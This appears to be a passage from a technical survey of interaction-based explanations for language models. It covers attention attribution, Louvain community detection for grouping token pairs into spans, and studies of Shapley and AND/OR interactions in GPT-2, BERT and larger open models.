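Each attention head produces a table of weights for pairs of tokens, which makes attention a tempting source of pair scores. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so a text of 128 tokens produces 144 tables and about 2.4 million weights. To get one score per pair, a researcher has to choose a head or combine several, and then decide what to do when the weight from i to j is high but the weight from j to i is near zero.

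Attention weights are never negative, so they can't distinguish a pair that raises the output from one that lowers it. A token's weights in a head also have to add up to 1, even if no other token is relevant. *Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) shows a BERT head in which many tokens put large weights on the marker that separates the two sentences, although these links contributed little to the prediction. In higher layers, a large weight on the position of a word such as "fails" may have nothing to do with that word, since earlier layers have already mixed in information from other words.

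### The dispute of 2019

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights mostly fail to explain predictions. In recurrent classifiers with a single layer of attention, they found that the weights often disagreed with gradient-based scores, and that very different weights could leave the prediction almost unchanged. For example, if a head splits its attention 0.9 to 0.1 between two tokens with identical vectors, any other split between them gives the same weighted average. Serrano and Smith reached a similar conclusion the same year.

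In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that a model learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacement weights invented for one input don't prove that the original weights were arbitrary. They proposed several other tests and, according to Hao and colleagues, concluded that the earlier work had not disproved that attention is useful for interpretation.

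Both sides had a point, but they disagreed about whether attention ranks single words correctly. Neither outcome would have established whether an attention weight between two words reveals an interaction.

### Attention attribution

Hao and colleagues accept that a large weight may not matter and multiply each weight by the sensitivity of the output to it. For a head h with a table of weights A<sub>h</sub>, the scores are

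$$\text{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\, d\alpha$$

Here A contains the attention tables of all heads in a layer, F(αA) is the output when all the weights in them are scaled by α, and ⊙ multiplies each weight by its own integral. This is Integrated Gradients with attention weights as the inputs. The path starts from a layer in which no token attends to any other. A link with a weight of 0.6 scores 0 if changing the weight doesn't affect the output, while a link with a weight of 0.1 and an average gradient of 5 scores 0.5. Twenty points on the path were enough in practice, and a text of 128 tokens took about a second.

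In the BERT head that attended heavily to the separator, the large attribution scores were instead on the links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other, which fits the model's prediction of contradiction. Hao and colleagues also tested the scores by removing heads. When they kept only the 10 percent of heads with the highest attribution, accuracy on an NLI dataset was about 60 percent, compared with about 40 percent for an established pruning method. This is good evidence that the scores identify heads that matter, but a head can matter without making two words interact.

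In a more aggressive test, Hao and colleagues inserted the highest-scoring word patterns from some inputs into others. Adding "with" and "math" to the second sentence lowered BERT's accuracy on entailment examples from 82.87 percent to 0.8 percent. The effect depended on the order and position of the inserted words, so combinations may have been involved, but Hao and colleagues don't report the effect of each word alone.

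### Scaling one layer at a time

Attention weights in higher layers depend on what lower layers have computed. Ye, Nair and Durrett (2021), in *Connecting Attributions and QA Model Behavior on Realistic Counterfactuals*, argue that scaling all layers at once ignores this and can distort the gradients for the lower ones. Their layer-wise version scales the attention weights one layer at a time, while the model computes attention in the other layers as usual. It then adds up each pair's scores over all heads and layers.

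Scaling the layers together can give a different total credit from scaling them separately. Suppose information has to pass through one link in layer 1 and another in layer 2, and the output is the product of the two weights, both equal to 1. Scaling both layers together gives each link 0.5, for a total of 1. Scaling them separately gives each link 1, for a total of 2, because removing either link would reduce the output to zero. The layer-wise scores add up correctly within each layer but count the same effect again in the next, so their sum over layers has no natural scale. The sum can still be useful for ranking pairs.

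Ye and colleagues describe the original method as scaling all layers at once. But Hao and colleagues explain their formula for one layer and say it starts from the absence of attention "in a layer", so the two versions may be more similar than the comparison suggests. In question-answering tests with RoBERTa, the layer-wise scores predicted the model's behaviour much better than the all-at-once scores on one type of question and about equally well on another.

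### Attention without interaction, and the reverse

Both attention scores assume that a link between two tokens gives some information about their joint effect. Two small invented models show how this assumption can fail. In both models, the classifier reads only the vector at the position of "impress", attention depends only on position, and masking a word sets the number it carries to 0.

The copying model has one attention head. At "impress", the head puts a weight of 0.5 on "never", 0.25 on "fails" and 0.25 on "impress" itself. These words carry the numbers 2, 2 and 6, so the output is 1 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 3. This is the adding model from earlier, built with attention, and no two words interact.

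In the combining model, "impress" puts an attention weight of 0.5 on each of the other two words, which again each have a value of 2, so each word adds 1 at the position of "impress". After attention, a transformer applies a feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each position separately. Here that layer computes max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), as in the ReLU example, so the output is 1 only if "never" and "fails" are both present.

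| Model | Pair | Attention weight | Attention attribution | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | never, impress | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Copying | fails, impress | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Copying | never, fails | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Combining | never, impress | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Combining | fails, impress | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Combining | never, fails | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Attention attribution corrects for attention weights that don't affect the output, but it doesn't solve this problem. In the copying model, a link's score is only the separate effect of the word whose information passes through it. In the combining model, the only pair that interacts has no link to score. Integrated Hessians would give the pair "never" and "fails" a score of about 0.17 after smoothing, because it takes derivatives with respect to the words, however the model combines them.

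Attention still helps show the routes that information takes between positions. In a transformer whose output is read from one position, information from two words can't combine until attention has moved it to the same position. A high attribution score means that a route mattered for the output, but researchers have to test separately whether two words interact, for example by blocking two links one at a time and then together.

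This distinction matters in BERT too. Its classifier reads the final vector of a special marker at the start of the text. Hao and colleagues observed that almost all links between this marker and other tokens in the last layer had positive attribution scores. In that layer, a word can pass information to the marker only through such a link, whether or not the word interacts with any others.

### Decoder models

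Hao and colleagues used BERT and Ye and colleagues used RoBERTa, models in which any token can attend to any other. Most current models that generate text are decoders, in which a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. "Fails" can attend to "never" but not the reverse, so the direction of a link reflects word order more than influence. A decoder also predicts the next token from the last position. The model can combine information from two words in a prompt there, or at any position after both of them, without a direct link between the words, so the situation in the combining model may well be common.

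There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026 on pair scores from attention in decoders. Sun cites recent work that adapts explanation methods to decoder-only models and multi-token answers, but discusses it under highlights, which score single tokens. The closest scores are the meta-attributions that Baniecki and colleagues computed for a few Gemma 3 prompts. They measure the dependence between words by masking them, which doesn't require assuming that attention is interaction.

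Attention attribution is feasible for a larger model. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads in 32 layers, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 512 million permitted links. With 20 points per layer, the layer-wise method would need 640 forward and backward passes, far fewer than the 40,000 runs of SPEX. However, storing all the attention tables takes a lot of memory.

Such scores could serve as a low-compute filter, since checking a candidate pair with a second difference in one context takes only four runs. But a filter that keeps only strongly linked pairs would discard the pair "never" and "fails" in the combining model before anyone checked it.

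## Grouping token pairs into spans by community detection

A list of token pairs is hard to read even when every score is right. One premise in SNLI, a widely used NLI dataset, describes "One tan girl with a wool hat" who runs and bends over something, and a second person, also in a wool hat, who sits on the ground. The hypothesis is "A boy runs into a wall". With 26 words in the premise and 6 in the hypothesis, there are 156 pairs. The contrast between the girl and the boy may be spread over the pairs "girl"/"boy", "tan"/"boy" and "One"/"A", and a reader can't tell which of the two hats a pair like "hat"/"boy" refers to.

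Scoring spans directly would avoid this, but the two sentences contain 7,371 possible span pairs. Ray Choudhury and colleagues therefore start from token pairs and use a graph algorithm to assemble the spans:

1. Choose one attention head in the model's top layer.
2. Keep only its weights between tokens in different parts of the input.
3. Treat the tokens as nodes and the weights as links, and divide this graph into groups with the Louvain method.
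4. Join neighbouring tokens of a group into spans.
5. Pair the spans across the two parts, add up the weights between them, and rank the pairs by this sum.

For the sentences above, one of the top-ranked pairs in the paper is "One tan girl" and "a boy".

### Choosing an attention head

The researchers used six fine-tuned models, four versions of BERT and two of RoBERTa. In each, a classifier scores a label by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the final vector of the special marker at the start of the text, using learned weights. In BERT-base, this vector has 768 numbers, and each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64. The method cuts the vector into 12 slices of 64 numbers and treats each slice as one head's contribution.

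There are two ways to choose among the slices. The classifier-weight version picks the slice j with the largest value of

$$\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(c_{j,i})\,w_{j,i}$$

where c<sub>j,i</sub> is a number in the slice and w<sub>j,i</sub> is its weight for the predicted label. In other words, it adds the weights of the positive numbers and subtracts the weights of the negative ones. The scalar-mix version freezes the model and trains a new classifier on a weighted sum of the slices, with one weight per head. It then picks the head with the largest weight.

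The classifier-weight version ignores the size of the values in each slice. Suppose one slice contains 0.1 and 0.1, with weights of 3 and 3, and another contains 2 and 2, with weights of 1 and 1. The method selects the first slice because its weights sum to 6 rather than 2, although that slice adds only 0.6 to the label's score and the second adds 4. Scalar mix has a different limitation, which is that it selects one head for the whole task, while the classifier-weight version can select a different head for each input.

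Both versions also wrongly assume that a slice of the final vector belongs to one head. After attention, each BERT layer multiplies the combined output of its heads by a matrix, adds the layer's input and applies a feed-forward network. The matrix and the network can move information from any head into any slice. If each of two heads produced a single number and the matrix swapped them, the method would pick the wrong head every time. Switching off one head at a time and measuring how much the label's score falls would be more reliable, and would take only 12 extra runs in BERT-base.

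Ray Choudhury and colleagues argue against averaging heads because different heads capture different relations between words, but using a single head also loses some of these relations. If one head links "women" to "men" and another links "running" to "walking", the explanation will contain only one of the two contrasts. They mention a graph with a separate layer of links for each head as future work.

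### Links the prediction doesn't use

The selected head has a weight for every pair of tokens. The method drops the weights between tokens in the same sentence, so the explanation compares the two sentences. This leaves a bipartite graph, in which every link connects a token in one sentence to a token in the other.

Ray Choudhury and colleagues use the top layer because it produces the final vector for the classifier. However, the classifier uses only the special marker's vector, and the only attention weights in the top layer that affect this vector are the marker's own. The weight from "women" to "men" changes only the vector at "women", which the classifier doesn't use. Replacing every weight in the graph with a random number would therefore leave the model's prediction unchanged.

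The weights may still contain useful information, because if lower layers have compared "women" with "men", the top layer may link the two words as well. Researchers would have to test for this correlation, however, whereas weights taken from a lower layer can at least affect the output.

### Modularity and the Louvain method

Community detection divides a graph into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. Just minimising the weight between groups wouldn't work, because putting every node in one group reduces it to zero. Modularity instead compares the weight inside each group with the weight one would expect there by chance:

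$$Q = \sum_c \left[\frac{L_c}{m} - \left(\frac{d_c}{2m}\right)^2\right]$$

Here m is the total weight of all links, L<sub>c</sub> is the weight of the links inside group c, and d<sub>c</sub> is the sum of the weights at each of its nodes, which counts links inside the group twice. The squared term is the share of the weight expected inside the group if every node kept its total weight but distributed its links at random. This formula is for undirected links. Ray Choudhury and colleagues use a directed version because "women" may attend to "men" more than "men" attends to "women".

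An invented example uses only the content words of "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking". The links between "women" and "men" and between "running" and "walking" each have a weight of 4. The links between "women" and "walking" and between "running" and "men" each have a weight of 1. The four weights add up to 10, and the weights at each word add up to 5.

| Groups | Modularity |
|---|---|
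| women, men; running, walking | 0.3 |
| all four words together | 0 |
| each word alone | −0.25 |
| women, walking; running, men | −0.3 |
| women, running; men, walking | −0.5 |

In the first row, each group contains 4/10 of the weight, compared with an expected share of (10/20)² = 0.25. The two differences of 0.15 add up to 0.3.

Testing every division is impossible for large graphs. Blondel, Guillaume and colleagues (2008), in *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks*, introduced the Louvain method as a fast approximation and applied it to networks as large as a web graph with 118 million nodes. It repeats two phases:

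1. Every node starts in a group of its own. The algorithm visits the nodes one by one and moves each to the neighbouring group that raises modularity most, if any does. It keeps going until no single move helps.
2. Each group becomes one node in a smaller graph, and the links between groups become links between the new nodes. The first phase then starts again on this graph.

The method stops when modularity no longer rises. In the example, moving "women" to the group of "men" raises modularity by 0.275, while moving "women" to the group of "walking" would lower it by 0.025. "Running" then joins "walking", which raises modularity by another 0.275, to 0.3. In the second phase, merging the two groups would lower modularity to 0, so the algorithm stops.

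### From groups to spans

The graph has no links within a sentence, so "Two" and "women" can be grouped together only through their links to the other sentence. Suppose the example also includes "Two" and "are", each linked to its counterpart in the other sentence with a weight of 3. Four other links have a weight of 1: "Two" with "men", "women" with "Two", "are" with "walking", and "running" with "are".

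Louvain then groups each word with its counterpart and stops at a modularity of 0.44, so the explanation consists of four pairs of single words. But if the four weaker links have a weight of 2 instead of 1, the second phase merges the "Two"/"Two" group with "women"/"men", and "are"/"are" with "running"/"walking". Modularity rises from 0.33 to 0.42, and the explanation pairs "Two women" with "Two men" and "are running" with "are walking". The phrases in an explanation can therefore depend on small differences in the weights of function words.

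Ray Choudhury and colleagues note as a limitation that their method gives spans at only one level, while their annotators marked both short and long spans. Showing the results of both phases might fix this, since in the example the first phase finds the short pairs and the second finds the long ones.

If a group's tokens aren't neighbours, the group produces more than one span per sentence. Ray Choudhury and colleagues pair every span from one part with every span from the other, so two spans in the premise and three in the hypothesis give six pairs. Sun and colleagues, who used the same approach to compare explanation types, describe one span pair per group.

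### Scoring span pairs

In the original method, the score of a span pair is the sum of the weights between the tokens in one span and the tokens in the other. This favours long spans. Two ten-token spans have 100 links between them, and even if these are weak, their sum can exceed the weight of a single strong link.

Sun and colleagues say they average the weights instead, but their printed formula divides the sum by the number of tokens in the two spans, not by the number of token pairs. CLUE, a later method that Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025) apply to larger models in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, uses a similar formula that divides by the number of tokens in one of the two spans. The table shows the result of each formula for a strong link between two words and for a pair of ten-word spans whose links are all weak.

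| Score | "women" and "men", weight 4 | Two ten-word spans, every weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of weights | 4 | 50 |
| Sum divided by tokens in both spans | 2 | 2.5 |
| Sum divided by tokens in one span | 4 | 5 |
| Average over token pairs | 4 | 0.5 |

Only the average over token pairs ranks "women" and "men" first. The printed formulas reduce the advantage of long spans without removing it, although either paper's code may differ from its formula. A true average favors short spans instead. In the version of the example with the phrases, adding "Two" to both spans would lower the score from 4 to 2.75. Neither rule is obviously right, but the ranking depends so much on length that it is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used.

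### Node order and text length

*Community as a Vague Operator* (2022) describes Louvain as a greedy algorithm, which takes the best available step each time. Early steps can rule out better divisions later, so the result may depend on the order in which the algorithm visits the nodes.

The order in which the algorithm visits words can change the explanation, even for the same model and text. Suppose the link between "women" and "men" has a weight of 3, the link between "running" and "men" has 5, the link between "running" and "walking" has 3, and "women" and "walking" have no link. If the algorithm visits "women" and "walking" first, "women" joins "men", "walking" joins "running", and the final modularity is 0.045. If it visits "men" first, "men" joins "running", and the other two words then join the same group, which gives a modularity of 0.

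For short texts, a researcher can easily fix this by running the algorithm many times with random orders and keeping the division with the highest modularity, because each run is fast. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework*, extracted span pairs from a T5 model in about 3 milliseconds for inputs of 5 to 19 tokens and 14 milliseconds for inputs of 40 to 69 tokens. Extracting token pairs alone took between 0.4 and 2 milliseconds.

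Repeated runs don't help with the resolution limit, a weakness of modularity itself. Merging two groups raises modularity whenever the weight between them is greater than

$$\frac{d_1 d_2}{2m}$$

where d<sub>1</sub> and d<sub>2</sub> are the sums of the weights at their nodes. In the original example with four words, both sums are 10 and the weight between the groups is 2. The groups stay separate because the threshold is 100/20 = 5. Now suppose that the same four words, with the same weights, are part of a longer text whose other words have links only among themselves. Once the total weight in the graph exceeds 25, the threshold falls below 2, and merging the groups raises modularity. The contrast between women and men would then share a group with the contrast between running and walking, purely because the text is longer.

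A paragraph of evidence in fact checking can be several times as long as an NLI premise, so small but distinct contrasts are more likely to merge there. *Faster unfolding of communities* (2015) calls modularity flawed but still one of the most popular measures in the field. *Fast unfolding of communities in large networks: 15 years later* (Blondel, Guillaume and Lambiotte, 2023) surveys other quality functions that researchers have used with the Louvain method. These functions could also replace modularity in span explanations.

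### Broken phrases and unnamed relations

Ray Choudhury and colleagues show some top-ranked span pairs from the classifier-weight version on SNLI, along with their own judgements of each.

| Top pair | Judgement | Hypothesis | Premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ocean waves; beach | correct | "A family is at the beach." | "A young family enjoys feeling ocean waves lap at their feet." |
| feeling; is | incorrect | "A family is out at a restaurant." | the same |
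| A couple; married | correct | "The couple is married." | "A couple walk hand in hand down a street." |
| hand; together | incorrect | "A couple is walking together." | the same |

"Correct" here means that a person can see a relevant relation between the spans, whether or not the model used it. A model might also rely on words like "feeling" and "is", even though they explain nothing to a reader. "Hand" and "together" would probably have made sense if the span had been "hand in hand". For the premise about the tan girl and the hypothesis "A man watches his daughter leap", the paper lists two different top pairs, presumably from different models. It judges "girl" and "daughter" correct, and "while" and "watches" incorrect.

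The algorithm forms spans from neighbouring words but does not otherwise favour complete phrases. One could adjust the spans to match the phrases in a parse tree, or add links between neighbouring words so that they tend to stay together. Either change would make the output more readable, but some span boundaries would then come from grammar rather than the model.

The explanation also doesn't name the relation between two spans. A reader who sees "One tan girl" and "a boy" has to notice the conflict, and can't tell whether the model treats the pair as a conflict or a match. CLUE adds labels by giving GPT-4o the full texts and asking whether each pair agrees, disagrees or is unrelated. The labels make the output easier to read, but they come from GPT-4o and may not match how the explained model treats the relation.

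### Shapley and gradient scores as links

The graph can be built from scores other than attention. Sun and colleagues applied Louvain to three kinds of pair scores from BERT-base and BART-base: Bivariate Shapley values, top-layer attention weights, and layer-wise attention attribution. For Bivariate Shapley, they averaged the scores in the two directions to get one score per pair.

Layer-wise attribution avoids the problem with the top layer of BERT, because links that the prediction doesn't use score 0 and the pair's total comes from lower layers. It also combines all the heads, so there is no need to choose one.

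Bivariate Shapley values test the model's behaviour more directly, but they include part of each word's separate effect, so a model without interactions could still produce a graph full of links for Louvain to cluster. Shapley interaction scores would be a better choice.

Scores from masking or gradients can also be negative, whereas modularity assumes that weights are positive. Its formula divides by the total weight, which is 0 if the pair "women" and "men" scores 4 and the pair "running" and "walking" scores −4. Taking absolute values solves this but no longer distinguishes pairs that support a prediction from pairs that oppose it. Running Louvain separately on the positive and negative scores would preserve the distinction.

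Sun and colleagues suspect that Louvain limits how completely the spans cover what a model used, regardless of which pair scores it starts from.

### Other ways to group words

The simplest alternative is to merge any interacting pairs that share a word, as Archipelago does. If "women" interacts with "men" and "men" interacts with "running", all three words form a group. This doesn't require computing modularity, but a single weak link can join two otherwise separate groups unless a threshold removes it first.

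In 2021, Hanjie Chen and colleagues proposed learning the groups through masks that keep or remove several words together. The advantage of this method is that it bases the groups on changes in the model's prediction. Ray Choudhury and colleagues object that a group can contain words from arbitrary positions, so it may not form a phrase that makes sense to a reader. Joining neighbouring words afterwards, as in the Louvain approach, would partly address this.

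Hierarchical explanations divide a text into phrases at several levels. Chen, Zheng and Ji's 2020 method starts with the full text and repeatedly splits it where the two sides interact least. In the running example "never fails to impress", separating "never" from the other words would cut an interaction of 6, while separating "impress" from "never fails" would cut one of −1, so the first split separates "impress" and keeps the double negative together. The interaction trees that Die Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2021 start with single words and merge neighbouring words or phrases that interact strongly. They would first merge "never" and "fails", whose Shapley interaction score is 7, compared with 0 for "fails" and "impress".

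These hierarchies suit a single sentence better than the Louvain method does. They measure interactions by masking and can show that "never fails" works as a unit. But like Integrated Directional Gradients, they combine only neighbouring parts of a text, so they don't suit comparisons between a premise and a hypothesis.

### Encoder-decoder and decoder models

Yuan and colleagues extracted span pairs from T5 and BART, which have an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. They took the pair scores from the most important head in the decoder's final attention layer. This is a slightly odd choice for T5, because its decoder attends from the words it generates to the input, rather than between input words.

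Yuan and colleagues also tested the method on ComVE, a dataset in which the model has to say which of two statements goes against common sense. The first part of the input is always the same question, and the second part contains both statements. The bipartite graph therefore links words in the question to words in the statements, although the more interesting comparison is between the two statements. Yuan and colleagues suggest that pairs linking the question to the statements may be less informative than highlighting important words in the statements. The method needs the input to be divided into the parts that the task compares.

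CLUE, the main application of the method to decoder-only models, uses the span pairs to guide written explanations of why a model is uncertain. The models are Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-IT, OLMo-2-13B-Instruct and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and each input is a claim with two or three passages of evidence. With two passages, CLUE builds three graphs, one for each pair of texts. The graph of the two passages lets it find conflicts within the evidence, which the original method doesn't cover. But a conflict that depends on all three texts can only appear as separate pairs.

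CLUE averages the attention weights in both directions between each pair of tokens. In a decoder, one of the two weights is always 0, so the average is half the other weight. Halving all the weights changes neither the groups nor the ranking.

The choice of layer matters more. CLUE uses the final layer, where attention weights between a word in the claim and a word in the evidence can't affect the vector at the last position, which determines the answer. BERT has the same problem. Slicing the final vector may not carry over either. In Gemma-2-9B, the 16 heads of a layer produce 4,096 numbers in total, while the final vector has 3,584, so a slice isn't the same size as a head's output.

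Manual inspection of CLUE's results found fragmentary spans and some wrong relation labels. Sun, Warren and colleagues propose mild constraints during community detection to get more complete phrases. They also expect models with around 70 billion parameters to write better explanations. They may be right, but a larger model wouldn't by itself fix the spans, because the same algorithm would still build them from attention weights.

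## What interactions show about how language models combine words

An explanation of one sentence can show that a model combined two particular words. Researchers can average interaction scores over many sentences to study whether a model tends to combine words that belong together grammatically, or whether its combinations change during training. Highlights can't show these patterns because they divide every joint effect among single words.

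### Syntax and idioms in GPT-2 and BERT

In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) calculated Shapley-Taylor scores for pairs of tokens in Wikipedia text. They used two small models, GPT-2 and BERT-base. GPT-2 is autoregressive, meaning it predicts the next token from the earlier ones. BERT is a masked model, which predicts a hidden token from the words on both sides.

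Both models output a probability for every token in their vocabulary, so each pair of input tokens has thousands of second differences. The researchers treat these as a vector and divide its length by the length of the vector for the unaltered text. The result is never negative, so it measures how strongly two tokens interact but can't distinguish synergy from redundancy.

Grammatically related words tend to be close together, which makes it hard to separate the effect of grammar from that of distance. Interaction scores fell steadily as the two tokens got further apart, and also as the pair got further from the token the model was predicting. In their other tests, Singhvi and colleagues therefore compared only pairs that match on both distances.

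They also conclude from the fall that the models treat distant text more like a bag of words, in which combinations don't matter. The scores alone don't show this, because distant words may just have less effect on the output overall. Suppose two nearby words each change the output by 0.4 and have an interaction of 0.2, while two distant words each change it by 0.04 and have an interaction of 0.02. The distant pair's interaction is a tenth the size of the nearby pair's, but it is just as large relative to the words' separate effects.

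The researchers measured grammatical closeness with dependency trees, which link each word to the word it modifies. In "a very old house", "very" is one link away from "old" and two from "house". If models combine grammatically close words more, the correlation between the number of links and the interaction score should be negative. For GPT-2, all 15 reported correlations were negative, between −0.05 and −0.09. For BERT, five were negative and five positive, ranging from −0.09 to 0.04.

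The paper calls the correlation for GPT-2 strong, but even −0.09 means the number of links accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in the ranking of pairs. With enough pairs, a correlation this small can still be statistically significant. The paper also leaves out combinations of distances where the correlation was not significant, so the reported values may exaggerate the typical effect.

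The results for idioms are more convincing. Singhvi and colleagues used an automatic tagger to separate strong multiword expressions from weak ones. "Close call" is strong because its meaning depends on the whole phrase, while "near miss" is weak because its words often occur together but keep their ordinary meanings. In both GPT-2 and BERT, tokens from the same expression interacted more than average pairs at the same distances, and tokens from strong expressions interacted more than those from weak ones. The second difference suggests that frequent co-occurrence alone doesn't explain the effect, since it should have given strong and weak expressions similar scores. The average scores were roughly 0.4 to 0.8 for GPT-2 and 0.2 to 0.4 for BERT.

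The researchers also tested a speech recognition model, where sounds interacted more at boundaries between consonants and vowels than between two consonants.

### Does the correlation show that a model uses syntax?

An earlier version of the same study, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* (Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues, 2024), also tested GPT-2 and BERT-base on Wikipedia text but came to the opposite conclusion, finding a stronger link with syntax in BERT than in GPT-2.

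| | Singhvi and colleagues, 2024 | Singhvi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum length of text | 50 tokens | 20 tokens |
| Correlation with syntactic distance, GPT-2 | negative, but weaker than in BERT | negative |
| Correlation with syntactic distance, BERT | negative | mixed |
| Stronger interaction within idioms, GPT-2 | mainly at larger distances | at all distances tested |
| Stronger interaction within idioms, BERT | at all distances tested | at all distances tested |

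*Shapley Interactions for Complex Feature Attribution*, a precursor of both papers, also reports the syntactic pattern in masked models. The 2025 paper doesn't explain the reversal. The shorter texts or some other change in the calculation could be responsible, but in either case a finding that depends on such details is weak evidence about autoregressive and masked models in general. Scores are higher within idioms in all three papers, although the details vary.

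Even a stable correlation would not establish the cause. An adjective and its noun are close in the dependency tree, but their meanings are also related, and they often form familiar phrases. A stricter test would keep two words and their positions the same while changing the tree. For example, "with anchovies" modifies "pizza" in "ate pizza with anchovies", but "with friends" modifies "ate" in "ate pizza with friends". A model that combines words along the tree should show a stronger interaction between "pizza" and "with" in the first phrase. The last word differs too, so researchers would need many such phrases to rule out other explanations.

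BERT's mixed correlations also don't show that it ignores syntax, because a model can use grammatical information additively, which produces no interaction. Singhvi and colleagues cite work that recovered distances in the dependency tree from BERT's internal vectors. The evidence that interaction scores can detect grammar is better for artificial languages, where Jumelet and Zuidema knew which rules their models had learned.

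A strong interaction also doesn't simply mean that two tokens belong together. In an appendix, *Knowing Your Nonlinearities* reports a test of XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual masked model, on English, German and Turkish. Pieces of the same word interacted less than neighbouring tokens in general. The suggested reason is that the model can guess a missing piece from the rest of the word, so masking it removes little information. Interactions were also stronger when the model predicted the target token poorly. This could also affect the comparison of idioms with other phrases, because controlling for distance doesn't control for how hard the target is to predict.

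Singhvi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and covers only pairs, and that results for such small models may not apply to current ones.

### Choosing between AND and OR

A second line of research, associated with Quanshi Zhang of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, looks for interactions among any number of words. It describes a model's output as a sum of AND interactions, which are Möbius coefficients, and OR interactions, which contribute when at least one word in a set is present.

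A researcher has to decide how much of the output to explain with AND interactions and how much with OR interactions. Qin and colleagues split the output for every masked text into two parts, calculate AND interactions from one and OR interactions from the other, and adjust the split to minimize the sum of the interactions' absolute values. The table shows three possible splits for the earlier example of a fact-checking model that needs at least one of two copies of the same evidence.

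| Share of output explained by OR | AND interactions: first copy, second copy, both | OR interaction of the two copies | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1, 1, −1 | 0 | 3 |
| half | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| all | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The procedure picks the last row, which is also the most natural description. But all three rows reproduce the model's outputs exactly, as would any other split. With n words there are 2ⁿ masked texts and about twice as many interactions, so the outputs alone can't determine the interactions. The procedure chooses among the possible splits by preferring a short list of interactions.

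### The sparsity claim

The central claim of this research is that a few interactions account for most of a model's behaviour. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, say the number is usually 50 to 150 per input. To support this claim, they pooled the interactions from 20 random inputs for each of four model-dataset combinations and sorted them by strength. In each combination, a few interactions were strong and most were close to zero.

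There is also a mathematical argument, from *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts*. It shows that the number of AND interactions is limited if a model meets three conditions:

1. There are no interactions among very large sets of words.
2. The model's average confidence rises, or at least doesn't fall, as more words are unmasked.
3. Average confidence doesn't collapse when words are masked. With a share r of the words left, it is at least r<sup>p</sup> times its earlier value, for some fixed number p.

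Zhang and colleagues consider these conditions common in well-trained models. The first is reasonable for many tasks, though it rules out most of the possible interactions in a long text. It is less obvious that the other two hold for language. In the invented example "never fails to impress", the average output is 0 with one word present, −1 with two, and 3 with all three. This violates the second condition, because confidence falls before it rises, and it also violates the third. A longer text might still meet the conditions, since they concern averages, in which a single double negative would have less weight. The conditions are also doubtful when a model answers a question wrongly. Qin and colleagues measure the log-odds of the correct answer, which may well be lower for the full question than for a version with the misleading words masked.

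The measured sparsity is hard to interpret because the fitting procedure favors sparse solutions. Even if the outputs were random numbers, there would be a best split in which at least half of the interactions are zero, because there are twice as many interactions as outputs. A good control would be to shuffle a model's outputs among the masked texts, repeat the extraction, and compare the new curve with the original, since the difference would reflect the model rather than the procedure.

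Even a small share of the interactions can be too many for anyone to read as an explanation. One example in Qin and colleagues' paper is a multiple-choice question with 13 words that can be masked, nine in the question and four in the options. This gives 8,192 masked texts and 16,384 interactions. The top 3 percent, which the paper describes as enough to come close to the model's outputs, would be about 490 interactions.

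The interactions also depend on which words can be masked and how they are grouped. If a researcher always keeps "impress" in the running example, only "never" and "fails" can be masked, which leaves three AND interactions instead of seven. Their scores are −5 for each word and 10 for the pair, compared with −1, −2 and 4 before, because they now include the interactions with "impress". Merging "never fails" into one unit would remove the double negative from the list. Qin and colleagues tested versions of their analysis that treat uninformative words as fixed or merge related words, and report the same overall conclusions. This agreement supports their comparisons between models, but not the individual interactions.

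### Prompt sensitivity in 50 models

Qin and colleagues applied the method to 50 open models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions from the ARC and MMLU benchmarks. They wrote five versions of the prompt template with trivial differences in formatting. For each pair of templates, they compared the interactions among the words of the question and its options.

They first divide all strengths by the largest, roughly speaking, and keep the interactions that exceed 0.1 under at least one of the two templates. If an interaction has a strength of I under one template and I′ under the other, its change is

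$$\frac{|I - I'|}{(|I| + |I'|)/2}$$

An interaction scores 0 if it stays the same between two templates, 0.67 if it doubles, and 2, the maximum, if it changes sign. The model's interaction-based prompt sensitivity is the average of these scores over interactions, questions and pairs of templates.

The models' sensitivity scores ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. An interaction would have to grow about 4.5-fold to score 1.268 without changing sign. When a change of template altered a model's answer, only 2.7 to 6.8 percent of the interactions kept their sign and approximate size. Models with higher sensitivity scores also gave less consistent answers.

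Four factors went with lower sensitivity:

- Instruction-tuned models were almost always less sensitive than the base models they came from.
- Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones in the same series.
- Dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, were less sensitive than mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of them. This remained true when the number of parameters in use was similar.
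- Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered sensitivity, and the first example usually made the biggest difference.

The last result is less certain than it looks. The researchers chose the two templates with the highest average sensitivity when no examples were given, so sensitivity was likely to fall somewhat by chance alone. The printed prompts with examples also include an instruction to choose the single best answer, which the basic templates lack. That instruction could have stabilised the models even without the examples.

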